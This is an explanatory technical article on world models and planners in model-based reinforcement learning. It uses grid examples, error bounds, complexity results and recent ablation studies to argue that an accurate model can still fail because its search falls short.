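# World Models and Planning: Why an Accurate Model Can Still Fail for Lack of Search

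## What do the world model and the planner each do?

A world model predicts how an environment will change when an agent acts in it. Agents in model-based reinforcement learning and robotics pair this model with a planner, a procedure that tries out courses of action in the model and picks one to carry out. Chess shows that predicting and planning are different jobs. The rules of chess are a perfect model of the board, since they determine the position that follows every move. A beginner who knows all the rules still loses, because the good moves are hard to find among so many lines of play.

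The term "world model" is now used loosely. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) sorts the systems called world models into renderers, which output images; simulators, which output states; and planners, which output actions. In reinforcement learning, the term has a narrower meaning, close to that of a simulator. The world model, or transition model, takes a state and an action and returns the next state, while the planner chooses the action.

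### A grid with two rooms

The example is a grid of three rows and five columns. A wall fills the middle column except for a door in the top cell. The agent starts in the bottom row of the left room, next to the wall, and the goal is the cell directly on the other side. The number in each cell is the fewest moves needed to reach it from the start.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
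|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 3 | 2 | 3 (door) | 4 | 5 |
| Middle row | 2 | 1 | wall | 5 | 6 |
| Bottom row | 1 | 0 (start) | wall | 6 (goal) | 7 |

The *state* is a complete description of the situation, which here is the agent's cell. A robot usually has only observations, such as camera images, that show part of the state. The *actions* are up, down, left and right. A *transition* is a step from one state to the next through an action. For example, "up" from the start leads to the cell above, while "right" runs into the wall and leaves the agent where it was. The *reward* is a number that the agent receives after a transition, such as 1 for entering the goal and 0 for anything else. Many planners use a *goal*, a state that the agent should reach, instead of rewards.

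A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. The *value function* of a policy estimates the total future reward from each state, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 1} \gamma^{t-1} r_t\Big]$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a policy that takes the shortest route, the cell above the goal has a value of 1, the door 0.81 and the start about 0.59. The door has a higher value than the start even though it is further from the goal in a straight line. Applying the model repeatedly to a sequence of actions produces a *rollout*, a sequence of predicted states. The *horizon* is the number of steps ahead the planner searches.

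An agent on this grid can fail because of its predictions, its scores or its choice of plans to try. Suppose the model wrongly predicts a gap in the wall beside the start. The planner then returns "right, right" and the agent bumps into the wall.

Suppose now that the model is perfect, the horizon is three moves, and the planner ranks plans by a *planning cost*, here the straight-line distance from the last predicted cell to the goal. Walking to the door ends about 2.2 cells from the goal, while pushing against the wall three times ends 2 cells from it, so the planner chooses to push against the wall. This is a scoring failure, because the planner evaluated the useful plan but ranked a useless one above it.

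With the same perfect model and a longer horizon of six moves, there are 4<sup>6</sup> = 4,096 possible sequences, and exactly one ends at the goal. A planner that draws 300 sequences at random has about a 7% chance of including it. Missing it is a search failure, because the planner never tried a good plan that would have scored better under its own planning cost.

Any of these faults can leave the agent standing at the same wall, so its behaviour alone is not enough to identify the cause. One way to test for the cause is to swap the search method while keeping the model, planning cost and number of rollouts fixed, as *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does.

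### Searching over states

When the states are discrete, a planner can search over the states themselves. The simplest method is breadth-first search, which keeps a queue of states to examine and a record of every state found so far. Both initially hold only the start state. The search removes the first state from the queue and calls the model once for each action. If a resulting state is not yet in the record, the search adds it to the record and to the back of the queue, noting the state and action that led there. It repeats these steps until it finds the goal.

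States leave the queue in order of their distance from the start, so following the notes back from the goal gives a shortest path. On the grid, the cells one move away come out first, then those two moves away. The search finds the goal at six moves, after expanding at most ten cells and calling the model at most 40 times.

The search takes so little computation because it keeps a record of the states it has found. All 4,096 sequences stay within the same 13 open cells, and breadth-first search expands each cell only once, no matter how many sequences reach it. It will also find a path to the goal if the model contains one and the search budget (the number of model calls or the time the planner may use for one decision) doesn't run out first. But this method works only if the planner can recognise when two states are the same and there are few enough states to list. Camera images almost never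 repeat exactly, and a robot's joint can turn by any angle, so a robot's states can't be listed this way.

### Sampling action sequences

With continuous actions, planners often sample whole action sequences. The cross-entropy method (CEM) does this in rounds, and model predictive control (MPC) alternates between planning and acting. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses CEM to plan within an MPC loop.

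1. Draw a set of action sequences from a Gaussian distribution.
2. Roll each sequence out in the world model.
3. Compute the planning cost of each predicted outcome.
4. Keep the few sequences with the lowest cost, the "elites".
5. Refit the mean and spread of the distribution to the elites, draw a new set from it, and go through steps 2 to 5 again for a fixed number of iterations.
6. Execute the first part of the resulting plan in the real environment.
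7. Take a new observation and start again from step 1.

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical search budget. In each iteration, its planner draws 300 sequences and keeps 30. On Push-T, a benchmark in which a small round pusher must push a T-shaped block into a target position on a flat surface, the planner runs for up to 30 iterations, or up to 9,000 rollouts per decision. Yin and colleagues also give a figure of 9,000 for DINO-WM on this task. On the other tasks in *LeWorldModel*, the planner stops after 10 iterations, or 3,000 rollouts.

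The planning horizon is five model steps, each covering a block of five actions, so a plan is 25 actions long. One decision on Push-T takes 45,000 model calls. The controller executes all 25 actions before planning again, which is a rather coarse form of MPC.

Nine thousand rollouts can test only a tiny fraction of the possible plans. An action in Push-T consists of two numbers, so a plan of 25 actions has 50, and trying just two values for each would take about 10<sup>15</sup> rollouts. CEM manages with so few by relying on the early elites to lead it towards better plans. If none of the first 300 samples goes through the door, the elites will be the sequences that end up nearest the wall, and the next samples will gather around them. Maes and colleagues acknowledge that CEM isn't guaranteed to find the best plan when the cost has several separate low points, and that it becomes harder to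 use as the action space grows.

### Planning towards a picture of the goal

DINO-WM and LeWorldModel plan from camera images without needing to predict images. Both are *latent* world models, in which an encoder turns an image $o_t$ into a list of numbers $z_t$, called the latent state. A predictor takes $z_t$ and an action and outputs the latent state one step later. Training uses recorded trajectories without rewards and reduces the squared distance between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder computes from the actual next image.

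An encoder trained on that distance alone can give every image the same latent state, which makes prediction perfect but the model useless. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by using a frozen encoder from DINOv2, a vision network already trained on a large collection of images. Maes and colleagues train the encoder and predictor together and add a loss term that pushes the latent states towards a Gaussian distribution, so that they cannot all be the same.

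To set a task, the user supplies a picture of the desired outcome. The encoder turns the current image into $z_1$ and the goal image into $z_g$. CEM then looks for the actions whose rollout ends closest to the goal in latent space, with the planning cost

$$C = \lVert \hat{z}_H - z_g \rVert^2,$$

where $\hat{z}_H$ is the last predicted latent state. This is convenient, because one model serves any goal that someone can photograph or render. The weak point is the same as on the grid. The cost measures how similar two latent states are, and nothing in either training procedure makes that similarity proportional to the number of moves still to go.

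The size of the latent state also determines how much search an agent can do in a given time. DINO-WM represents each frame as 196 image patches with 384 numbers each, and Zhou and colleagues report that planning with only 1,000 rollouts takes 53 seconds on one graphics processor. LeWorldModel uses 192 numbers for a whole frame. It plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM and finishes a complete plan in under a second.

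Besides Push-T, two navigation tasks recur in this literature. In Wall, which Zhou and colleagues built, an agent must get from one room to another through a door in the wall between them. Two-Room, from the LeWorldModel tests, has nearly the same layout. A red dot must go from a random position in one room to a random target in the other through a single door.

Results on these tasks depend heavily on the planner. On Wall, Zhou and colleagues solved 74% of the tasks with DINO-WM when they executed each CEM plan to the end, and 96% when they replanned along the way. On Push-T, replanning helped less, raising success from 86% to 90%. They also tried gradient descent, which adjusts one action sequence step by step to lower the planning objective. Without replanning, it solved 28% of the Push-T tasks, against 86% for CEM with the same objective. This difference seems to come from the search.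 The gain from replanning is harder to attribute, because a fresh observation corrects prediction errors and also lets the planner search again from a new position.

LeWorldModel did worse than both DINO-WM and PLDM, an earlier latent model, on Two-Room, the simplest of the four tasks Maes and colleagues tested. They suggest at one point that the Gaussian term leaves the latent space poorly structured when an environment has so little variety. Yet a linear readout recovered the agent's position equally well from LeWorldModel's and PLDM's latent states, with a correlation of 0.996 for both. They conclude from this that the representation is not at fault and that the cause may be the dynamics model or the planning procedure. The two explanations are hard to reconcile, and a success rate can't be used to tell which is right.

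### Dyna and compounding error

The idea of an agent that learns a model and plans in it goes back to Dyna, an architecture Richard Sutton described in several papers in 1990 and 1991. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, he tested it on a maze of 6 by 9 cells with the same four actions and reward as the grid above. After each real move, the agent updated its world model and then made imagined moves in it, learning from real and imagined moves in the same way. With 100 imagined moves per real one, it had generally found the optimal path by its fourth trip. Halfway through the second trip, it already had a policy for much of the maze, while an agent without imagined moves had learned only the last step before the goal.

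Dyna plans in a different way from breadth-first search or CEM. Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, use the standard terms: *decision-time planning* consults the model while choosing an action, whereas *background planning*, as in Dyna, uses the model to improve a value function or policy that later acts without search. (Dreamer and MuZero, two later systems, likewise train value estimates and a policy alongside the model.)

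Sutton acknowledged that the experiments had limits, including "a trivial form of search control". The agent chose at random what to simulate, which is feasible in a maze small enough to explore completely.

As learned models moved to larger problems, the usual explanation for failure became compounding prediction error. A rollout feeds each prediction back into the model as the input for the next one. Asadi and colleagues point out that two errors then act together, since the model is imperfect and, after the first step, its input is wrong as well. Suppose that one prediction adds an error of at most $\epsilon$, and that the model stretches any error already in its input by at most a factor $L$. The error $e_h$ after $h$ steps then obeys

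$$e_{h+1} \le L\,e_h + \epsilon, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e_H \le \epsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}.$$

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same rate of growth. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $L = 1.2$, the bound is about 0.07 after five steps and 4.7 after 25. With $L = 0.9$, each error shrinks over later steps, and the bound never passes 0.1. The growth of error therefore depends heavily on the environment. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert and Pister, 2022) used simulated and real data to compare the effects of the system, the data and the training, and found that the system's dynamics had the most influence on the size and shape of the error.

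*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016) shows that a model with low one-step error can still be unfit for planning. In a simple shooting game, small bullseyes slide back and forth across the targets. The model predicts each screen from the previous screen alone, so it cannot predict which way a bullseye will move, though it can predict everything else perfectly. Even the model with the lowest possible one-step error soon produces a screen unlike any in the real game, and its predictions from that screen are worse still. After a few steps the targets dissolve and the rollout is useless for planning. Another model makes the same one-step mistakes on real screens but gives sensible predictions from damaged ones, and planning with it works.

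Most remedies limit how many steps in a row the model predicts from its own output. Asadi and colleagues train a separate predictor for each number of steps, so that every prediction starts from the real first state. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) uses short rollouts that branch off from real data, and its method works at horizons where other model-based methods fail entirely. DINO-WM and LeWorldModel predict the state five actions ahead at each step, which cuts a 25-action rollout to five predictions.

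*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, still lists compounding error among the field's open challenges.

Compounding error is a fault of the model, and Talvitie did not treat it as the only source of failure. His bound on the value that an agent loses by acting on its plans has two parts:

$$\text{lost value} \;\le\; \frac{4}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_{\text{val}} + \epsilon_{\text{mc}}$$

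The term $\epsilon_{\text{val}}$ measures how far the model misjudges the value of the policy that the planner follows in its rollouts. $\epsilon_{\text{mc}}$ covers the planner's limits and can stay large even when the model is perfect. The rest of Talvitie's analysis is about reducing $\epsilon_{\text{val}}$.

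## Why can an accurate model still lead to bad behaviour?

Talvitie's bound has one term for the model and one for the planner, and a short calculation gives the same kind of split for planners in general. Let $V^*$ be the value of $\pi^*$, the best policy in the real environment, and let $V^\pi$ be the value of the policy that the agent follows when its planner picks the actions. A hat marks the value that a policy has inside the world model. Adding and subtracting two of these model values gives

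$$V^* - V^\pi = \big(V^{*} - \hat V^{\pi^*}\big) + \big(\hat V^{\pi^*} - \hat V^{\pi}\big) + \big(\hat V^{\pi} - V^{\pi}\big).$$

The first and last brackets are each the difference between one policy's value in the real environment and its value in the model, so they shrink as the model improves. The middle bracket is the difference between the values of two policies in the model. It is at most the *planner's shortfall*, the difference between the best value any policy has in the model and the value in the model of the policy the planner found.

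Lobel and Parr (2024) follow these steps in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* for a planner that always finds the model's best policy. The middle bracket then can't be positive, so they drop it. It has to stay for a planner with a limited search budget, because it can then be positive.

### What a small model error costs

A standard result in reinforcement learning, the simulation lemma, limits the first and last brackets. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and $R$ and that the model predicts them correctly. Suppose also that, for every state and action, the model puts at most a share $\epsilon$ of the probability on the wrong next states. Then for any policy

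$$|V^\pi - \hat V^\pi| \le \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon R}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The misplaced probability can reduce the agent's return by at most the total reward it could still collect, $R/(1-\gamma)$, discounted by one step. The same loss can recur at every later step, and adding up these losses, with discounting, gives the second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

With $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent's return is at most 10. If $\epsilon = 0.001$, each of the two brackets is at most 0.09, so together they lower the return by at most 0.18.

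In Lobel and Parr's worst case, an agent stays in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but the model wrongly includes a 1-in-1,000 chance per step of moving to a state that gives no reward. The true value is 10 and the model's value is about 9.91, so the lemma is almost exact here. For poor models, the lemma overstates the possible error because it allows more probability to be misplaced at each step even when little is left to misplace. At $\epsilon = 0.2$, the formula gives an error of 18, although values only range from 0 to 10, while Lobel and Parr's exact limit is 6.4.

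*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) takes this tightness as a sign that further gains must come from how a model learns, since better analysis can't shrink the gap much. That conclusion is fair for the two model brackets, but greater accuracy alone does not reduce the middle one.

The lemma suits models that give probabilities over discrete states. A latent model such as DINO-WM outputs a single predicted vector, which is almost never exactly right, so its $\epsilon$ is 1 and the formula is useless. The earlier bound with the stretching factor $L$ fits such models better. The split into three brackets holds for both kinds of model.

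The planner's shortfall has no comparable limit. Suppose a safe takes a ten-digit code as a single action. The right code gives a reward of 1 immediately and at every later step, and a wrong one jams the lock permanently. The agent's model correctly predicts the outcome of any code, but a planner that tries 9,000 codes in the model has less than a one-in-a-million chance of including the right one. Its expected shortfall is therefore almost the full discounted reward of 10. If the agent had to make ten unrewarded moves before the rewards began, discounting would reduce the total to about 3.5, which is still 19 times the largest shortfall the model errors could cause.

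### When good plans are rare

*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a chain of states. At each state the agent has $A$ actions. One moves it a step along the chain, and all the others send it to an absorbing state, which it can never leave. Only the last state in the chain gives a reward.

The planner has a perfect model and a perfect value function. It draws $m$ random sequences of $n$ actions, rolls each one out and scores it by the rewards along the way plus the value of the state where it ends. A single wrong action makes the score exactly zero. Only one of the $A^n$ possible sequences contains no wrong action, so the chance of finding it is

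$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{1}{A^n}\Big)^m.$$

With ten actions and 1,000 samples, the chance that at least one sample succeeds is about 0.63 for a horizon of three steps and $10^{-7}$ for a horizon of ten. The planner would need ten billion samples to reach 0.63 at ten steps. Refining the samples as CEM does doesn't help until one of them succeeds, because all the failures have the same score and CEM can only choose its elites arbitrarily.

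Chang and colleagues note that the agent could avoid the failure by acting on the value function directly. It would look one step ahead, find that nine of the ten actions lead to a state of value zero, and take the tenth, using ten model calls per move. The longer search does worse because it applies the value function only at the end of each sequence, even though the function could have ruled out most sequences after the first action.

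In practice, the value function is learned and imperfect, and so are the policies that some planners use to suggest candidates. Chang and colleagues think many model-based methods search only about three steps ahead partly because the number of sequences grows with search depth. The more common explanation is compounding error, and both probably contribute.

For continuous actions, Gao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *IMWM*, prove a similar limit. Suppose that a plan consists of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, and that it succeeds only if it lies within a distance $r$ of some hidden target. The planning cost is as good as a yes-or-no cost can be: zero for every plan that succeeds and one fixed positive number for every plan that doesn't. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere, a planner that scores $N$ plans and then outputs one has a chance of success of at most

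$$(N+1)\,c_d\,r^d,$$

where $c_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions.

Until the planner hits the target, every answer it receives is the same, so the answers can't guide its next guess, and its guesses are equivalent to a list fixed in advance. Each guess covers a ball of radius $r$, and the chance that one of the balls contains the target is at most their total volume. This bound doesn't depend on the quality of the model, because the proof already assumes a perfect cost.

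The bound depends strongly on the number of dimensions. With 9,000 guesses and $r = 0.1$, the formula gives more than 1 for a plan of two numbers, so it rules nothing out, since 9,000 small discs could cover the square many times over. For a plan of ten numbers, the chance is at most about two in a million.

Two assumptions limit this result. The first is that the planner can use the model only by querying the cost of particular plans. Gao and colleagues point out that an optimiser able to inspect the cost function could read the target directly from it. The second is that the cost is completely flat outside the target, whereas a distance to a goal image usually gives a near miss a better score than a distant one. The theorem therefore proves that hard cases exist for every budget, but it does not show how often they arise. They do seem to arise in practice, since the planner in Gao and colleagues'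 experiments still failed on some tasks when the real environment replaced the learned model.

### When there are too many states

The chain is hard only for a planner that samples action sequences. Breadth-first search that keeps a record of visited states would need about 110 model calls for ten steps, because all the wrong actions lead to the same absorbing state. This method stops working when there are too many states to record.

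Sokoban is a puzzle about a warehouse worker who pushes boxes across a grid until each one stands on a storage cell. The worker can push only one box at a time and can never pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. The rules fit into a short program, which is a perfect world model. Take a room with 50 free cells and five identical boxes. The boxes can occupy

$$\binom{50}{5} = 2{,}118{,}760$$

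different sets of cells, and each leaves 45 cells for the worker. The product is 95,344,200 states, or about 95 million, though some of them can't be reached from a given start.

CEM used 45,000 model calls per decision on Push-T. With that many calls, breadth-first search could expand 11,250 Sokoban states, about one in 8,500 of those in this room. A computer running the written rules could expand far more and search the room completely. But ten boxes in the same room would give about 411 billion states. The number grows this quickly because each position of one box can be combined with every arrangement of the others, unless the planner can treat parts of the room separately.

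A cleverer planner can skip most of these states, but complexity theory limits how much this can help. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) studied STRIPS, a classical planning language that describes a state as a list of facts, each true or false, and an action by the facts it requires and the facts it changes. A problem with $n$ facts can have $2^n$ states, even though its description is short. Bylander proved that deciding whether such a problem has any plan is PSPACE-complete.

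PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class. Planning is in PSPACE even though a plan may be exponentially long, because a program can decide whether a plan exists without writing one out. The program tries each state as a possible halfway point and checks whether the start can lead to it and whether it can lead to the goal, splitting each half in the same way. It needs to store only a few states at a time.

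Bylander proved that planning is among the hardest problems in PSPACE by translating the computations of a computer with limited memory into planning problems. Each step of the computer becomes a STRIPS action, and a plan exists exactly when the computer accepts its input. A fast planner for all STRIPS problems could therefore quickly predict the result of any such computation. No such planner exists under the standard assumption that some problems in PSPACE can't be solved in polynomial time.

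In this setting the planner has a complete and exact model, every action has a certain outcome, and any plan that reaches the goal is acceptable, however long. The problem remains PSPACE-complete even when each action requires at most two facts to be true and changes at most two. It becomes tractable if actions have no preconditions, or if each changes only one fact and never requires a fact to be false. A slightly modified version of stacking blocks falls into the last group, and a planner can always solve it by putting every block on the table and then building the goal from the bottom up.

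Sokoban doesn't have such a shortcut in general. Culberson's *Sokoban is PSPACE-complete* constructs puzzles that work as computers. The positions of certain boxes represent the symbols in the computer's memory, and the corridors let the worker move only as the computer's rules permit. A wrong turn leaves some box permanently stuck. The puzzle has a solution exactly when the computer accepts its input.

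These are unusual worst cases. In Culberson's puzzles, the boxes never move more than a push or two from their storage cells, while in popular puzzles the worker has to bring them from farther away. Results of this kind also concern how difficulty grows with size, so they can't show that a particular planner can't solve a particular room. Under the usual assumption, they do rule out a planner that always works quickly once the model is right.

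### Looking ahead from the current state

An agent only has to choose its next action, not plan for every state. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) shows that an agent can do this without listing the states. The method works with any simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a random next state.

From the current state, the planner calls the simulator $C$ times for each of the $k$ actions. It repeats this from every resulting state, to a depth of $H$ steps. It then works backwards from the leaves to calculate values. An action's value is its reward plus the discounted average value of its $C$ sampled next states, and a state's value is the value of its best action.

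The number of samples per action, $C$, doesn't have to grow with the number of possible next states, because the planner only has to estimate an average, and a modest sample is enough to do that well. The running time is of order $(kC)^H$, which doesn't depend on the number of states, which can even be infinite, but does grow exponentially with the depth $H$. With two actions and three samples of each, the tree has 7,776 leaves at depth five and about 60 million at depth ten, and the proof requires far more than three samples.

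Kearns and colleagues also prove that a planner with only a simulator can't avoid this exponential growth. Their example is a binary tree of depth $H$ with a reward at one randomly chosen leaf. Calls to the simulator give no clue to where the reward is, so the planner has to search a fixed share of the $2^H$ leaves. The necessary depth depends on the discount factor and the loss the agent can tolerate. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and a loss of 0.01, it is about 44 steps, so the tree has $2^{44}$, or about 18 trillion, leaves.

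A good value function can again reduce the search needed. In its basic form, sparse sampling gives every leaf a value of zero, but Kearns and colleagues note that an estimate of the leaf's value can replace the zero. A better estimate allows a shallower tree.

Sparse sampling explores every action equally. UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees", concentrates on the actions that have done well so far. Every simulated run starts at the current state, and at each node it follows the child with the highest score,

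$$\bar X + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln p}{n}},$$

where $\bar X$ is the average reward of the earlier runs through that child, $n$ is the number of those runs and $p$ is the number of runs through its parent. The second term is a bonus for children that the search has rarely tried. Search methods of this family were behind strong Go programs, from MoGo to AlphaGo.

Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, found a problem that misleads UCT. It resembles a corridor of $D$ steps with an exit at each step. If the corridor has ten steps, the first exit gives a reward of 0.9, the second 0.8, and so on down to 0 at the tenth, while walking past all of them gives 1. Later exits give lower rewards, so the average reward for walking on looks poor and the search keeps returning to the first exits. UCT's exploration bonus is supposed to correct for this, but it is too small because its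 formula treats the rewards below a node as draws from a fixed distribution, when they depend on how well the search has explored that part of the tree.

The number of runs before UCT first finds the reward of 1 grows as an exponential of an exponential and so on, with more layers for longer corridors. For a variant with a larger bonus, the growth has only two layers. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, fixed an oversight in the original proofs and extended the two-layer result to the search used in AlphaGo and its successors. By their formula for the variant with the larger bonus, a corridor of 30 steps takes at least $2^{256}$ runs, or about $10^{77}$, while breadth-first search would get through a complete binary tree of that depth in about a billion steps.

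There are ways around this problem. Orseau and Munos note that the bound doesn't apply to a search that never visits a finished branch twice. AlphaGo's search also favours moves that a trained policy suggests, but the proof assumes that the policy rates both actions equally. A policy that had learned to keep walking would lead the search to the end of the corridor much sooner.

### What learning guarantees assume about the planner

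Guarantees about learning often don't account for the computation that planning requires. R-max, a well-known example, assumes that unexplored parts of the environment give the highest possible reward, so planning in its model leads it either to good rewards or to something new. Its guarantee limits the number of steps on which the agent behaves badly while it learns, but the proof assumes that the agent can solve its current model exactly or almost exactly.

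This assumption is harmless in a small maze. *Integrating Sample-Based Planning and Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Walsh, Goschin and Littman, 2010) considers environments that have exponentially many states but enough structure for an agent to learn the model from little data. The learning algorithms for these environments all needed a near-optimal planner, and the traditional planners that could guarantee near-optimal plans took time that grew with the number of states. An agent could therefore learn an accurate model quickly but be unable to plan with it.

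Walsh and colleagues replaced the traditional planners with sample-based ones, whose running time doesn't depend on the number of states. They set out conditions for such a planner and showed that the guarantee on learning still holds when it meets them. But the lower bound of Kearns and colleagues still applies to a planner that only samples from the model, so in the worst case the running time grows exponentially with the horizon instead. Asmuth and Littman (2012) used one of these planners to explore nearly optimally, and their guarantee also depended on an assumption about what the planner could do.

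### Why many problems are easy anyway

Planning would hardly ever work if the worst case were typical, but many problems are much easier. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) set out to explain why in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*. They studied agents that learn by trial and error, but their measure of difficulty comes from planning and applies just as well to search in a perfect model.

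They first collected 155 deterministic environments from common benchmarks: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen collection of video games and 33 grid worlds. A program listed every state and transition in each environment, with tens of millions of states in the largest. From these tables they could compute exact values for any policy, including one that picks every action at random.

In 104 of the 155 environments, an agent would act optimally if it always chose the action with the highest average return when all later actions are random. PPO, a popular learning algorithm that doesn't search, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of these 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51.

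The property suggests a very simple planner. It tries every sequence of $k$ actions, continues each one with $m$ random rollouts to the end of the episode, and averages the rewards. It takes the first action of the best sequence and then repeats the process. With $A$ actions this takes $A^k m$ rollouts per decision. Laidlaw and colleagues define the *effective horizon* by writing that number as a power of $A$:

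$$H_{\text{eff}} = \min_k \big(k + \log_A m_k\big),$$

where $m_k$ is the smallest number of random rollouts with which the planner finds an optimal policy at least half the time. A worst-case search needs on the order of $A^T$ sequences for an episode of $T$ steps. This planner needs $A^{H_{\text{eff}}}$ rollouts per decision, so it gains a great deal wherever the effective horizon is much shorter than the episode.

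In the absorbing chain, random rollouts almost never reach the reward, so the effective horizon is about as long as the chain. The grid with two rooms is nearly as bad if the agent has only six moves, because only one of the 4,096 possible sequences ends at the goal. If every correct action earns its own reward, the effective horizon hardly grows with the length of the episode, even if the agent receives all the rewards at the end. A random rollout that starts with a correct action still collects more on average than one that starts with a mistake, and the planner can detect the difference without searching to the end. The difficulty therefore depends less on how far away the reward is than on whether the results of mediocre plans help the planner find good ones.

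The first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway have an effective horizon of at most 10.2. The worst-case formula gives more than $10^{25}$ steps of experience for an environment of that size, while the formula based on the effective horizon gives about 180 million. In practice, PPO and DQN, another standard algorithm, each needed fewer than 1.5 million.

Across the collection, the effective-horizon formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the amount of experience PPO needed, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case formula. For DQN, the correlations were 0.74 and 0.15. The effective-horizon predictions were crude, typically off by a factor of 31 for PPO and 67 for DQN, but the worst-case formula was off by a factor of more than ten billion. Classical planning has a related measure called width, which is roughly the number of facts a search has to track together.

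The evidence covers only deterministic environments with a limited set of actions, which excludes robot arms and Push-T. Laidlaw and colleagues also cut some episodes short to keep the environment tables manageable. Benchmarks may be easier than other problems, since researchers tend to choose tasks on which their algorithms can make progress. The effective horizon also does not account for generalisation, the ability to reuse in one state what worked in a similar one. Computing it requires a complete table of the environment, which is already enough to work out the optimal policy.

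## How can one tell whether the model or the search failed?

Nobody can list every state and transition for an agent that plans from camera images, so researchers have to experiment to find out why it fails. They change one part, keep the rest fixed and see which failures disappear. Three groups did this in 2026 with agents that use CEM and a latent world model to plan towards a goal image. Gao and colleagues replaced the learned model with the real environment, and Yin and colleagues replaced the planner. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues computed the value of the planning objective for a plan they knew would work.

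### Replacing the model with the real environment

If an agent fails because its model predicts badly, it should succeed once the predictions are perfect. The oracle dynamics test checks this by using the simulator as the world model. The planner draws candidate action sequences as before, but the simulator runs each one from the current state, and the planner computes its usual planning cost on the last frame.

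Gao and colleagues ran this test with LeWorldModel on Two-Room and OGBench-Cube, in which a robot arm must push a cube to a target. They kept the encoder, the cost function, the replanning schedule and the budget of 9,000 rollouts per decision the same. Each success rate below comes from 600 episodes. The last two rows show the repairs they built afterwards.

| | Two-Room | OGBench-Cube |
|---|---|---|
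| Learned model | 87.7% | 66.2% |
| True dynamics | 85.5% | 76.8% |
| Learned model, search started from a demonstration | 98.2% | 88.3% |
| Learned model, full IMWM method | 99.2% | 94.7% |

On Two-Room, perfect predictions didn't help: the agent solved about 13 fewer episodes with them, a difference that could easily be chance. On OGBench-Cube, perfect predictions removed about 64 of 203 failures, so the learned predictor accounted for some of them, but 139 remained.

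Maes and colleagues suspected that either the dynamics model or the planning procedure caused LeWorldModel's weak results on the Two-Room task, but they left open which one. Using exact dynamics made no difference, which suggests that the planning procedure was the cause.

Even when the planner uses the true dynamics, a failure can come from either the search or the cost function. To distinguish them, Gao and colleagues recorded CEM's 300 candidates at two planning rounds in every episode and checked whether any reached the goal. In 86 of the 87 failed episodes on Two-Room, and in 127 of the 139 on OGBench-Cube, no candidate reached it in either round, so a better choice among those candidates could not have prevented the failure.

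It is less certain that the cost would have picked out a good plan if CEM had drawn one. When at least one candidate reached the goal, the cost ranked a successful one first in 99.6% of cases on Two-Room and 95.6% on OGBench-Cube. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that the ranking works, but successful plans made up about 93–95% of the candidates in those cases, so a random pick would have done nearly as well. CEM either settled on a region full of good plans or missed it altogether, so the figures don't show how the cost would rank one good plan among 299 bad ones. The cost may even have led CEM away from the door, as the straight-line distance did on the grid.

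IMWM's repair to the search gives better evidence of which one failed. IMWM keeps a bank of 3,000 short demonstrations for each task. At each decision, a separately trained encoder compares the current and goal images with the first and last images of every demonstration, and the planner retrieves the actions from the closest match. CEM then draws its first candidates around those actions instead of around zero.

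Starting the search from demonstrations, with the model and cost function unchanged, removed about 63 of 74 failures on Two-Room and 133 of 203 on OGBench-Cube. On Two-Room, the search was almost certainly at fault, because perfect predictions had not helped. On OGBench-Cube, starting from demonstrations may also have helped by keeping the search close to the training data, where the model predicts better.

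The full method also changes the cost function by adding a score from an "intuition model", which estimates how well a sequence of actions fits a start and goal image. Training raises the score for the actions that connected the two images and lowers it for actions from other demonstrations. The full method did much better on both tasks than the planner with true dynamics, but the comparison is unequal because that planner had no demonstrations to draw on.

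The gains were small on two other tasks. Success rose from 89.8% to 92.7% on Push-T and from 83.2% to 83.8% on Reacher, where a jointed arm must bring its tip to a target. Starting from a demonstration lowered success on Reacher to 64.8%, so IMWM has a gate that turns the demonstrations off when they look unreliable. Gao and colleagues first chose a configuration for each task, then set the gate's thresholds to reproduce those choices, using runs that they later included in the evaluation. How well the gate would choose for a new task is therefore unknown.

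Running the same search for longer made little difference. Over 50 episodes per task, doubling CEM's iterations from 30 to 60 raised success from 66% to 68% on OGBench-Cube and left it at 90% on Two-Room. Extra iterations mostly search more finely around the early elites, where there may be no good plan. Gao and colleagues did not test more samples per iteration, which might have helped more.

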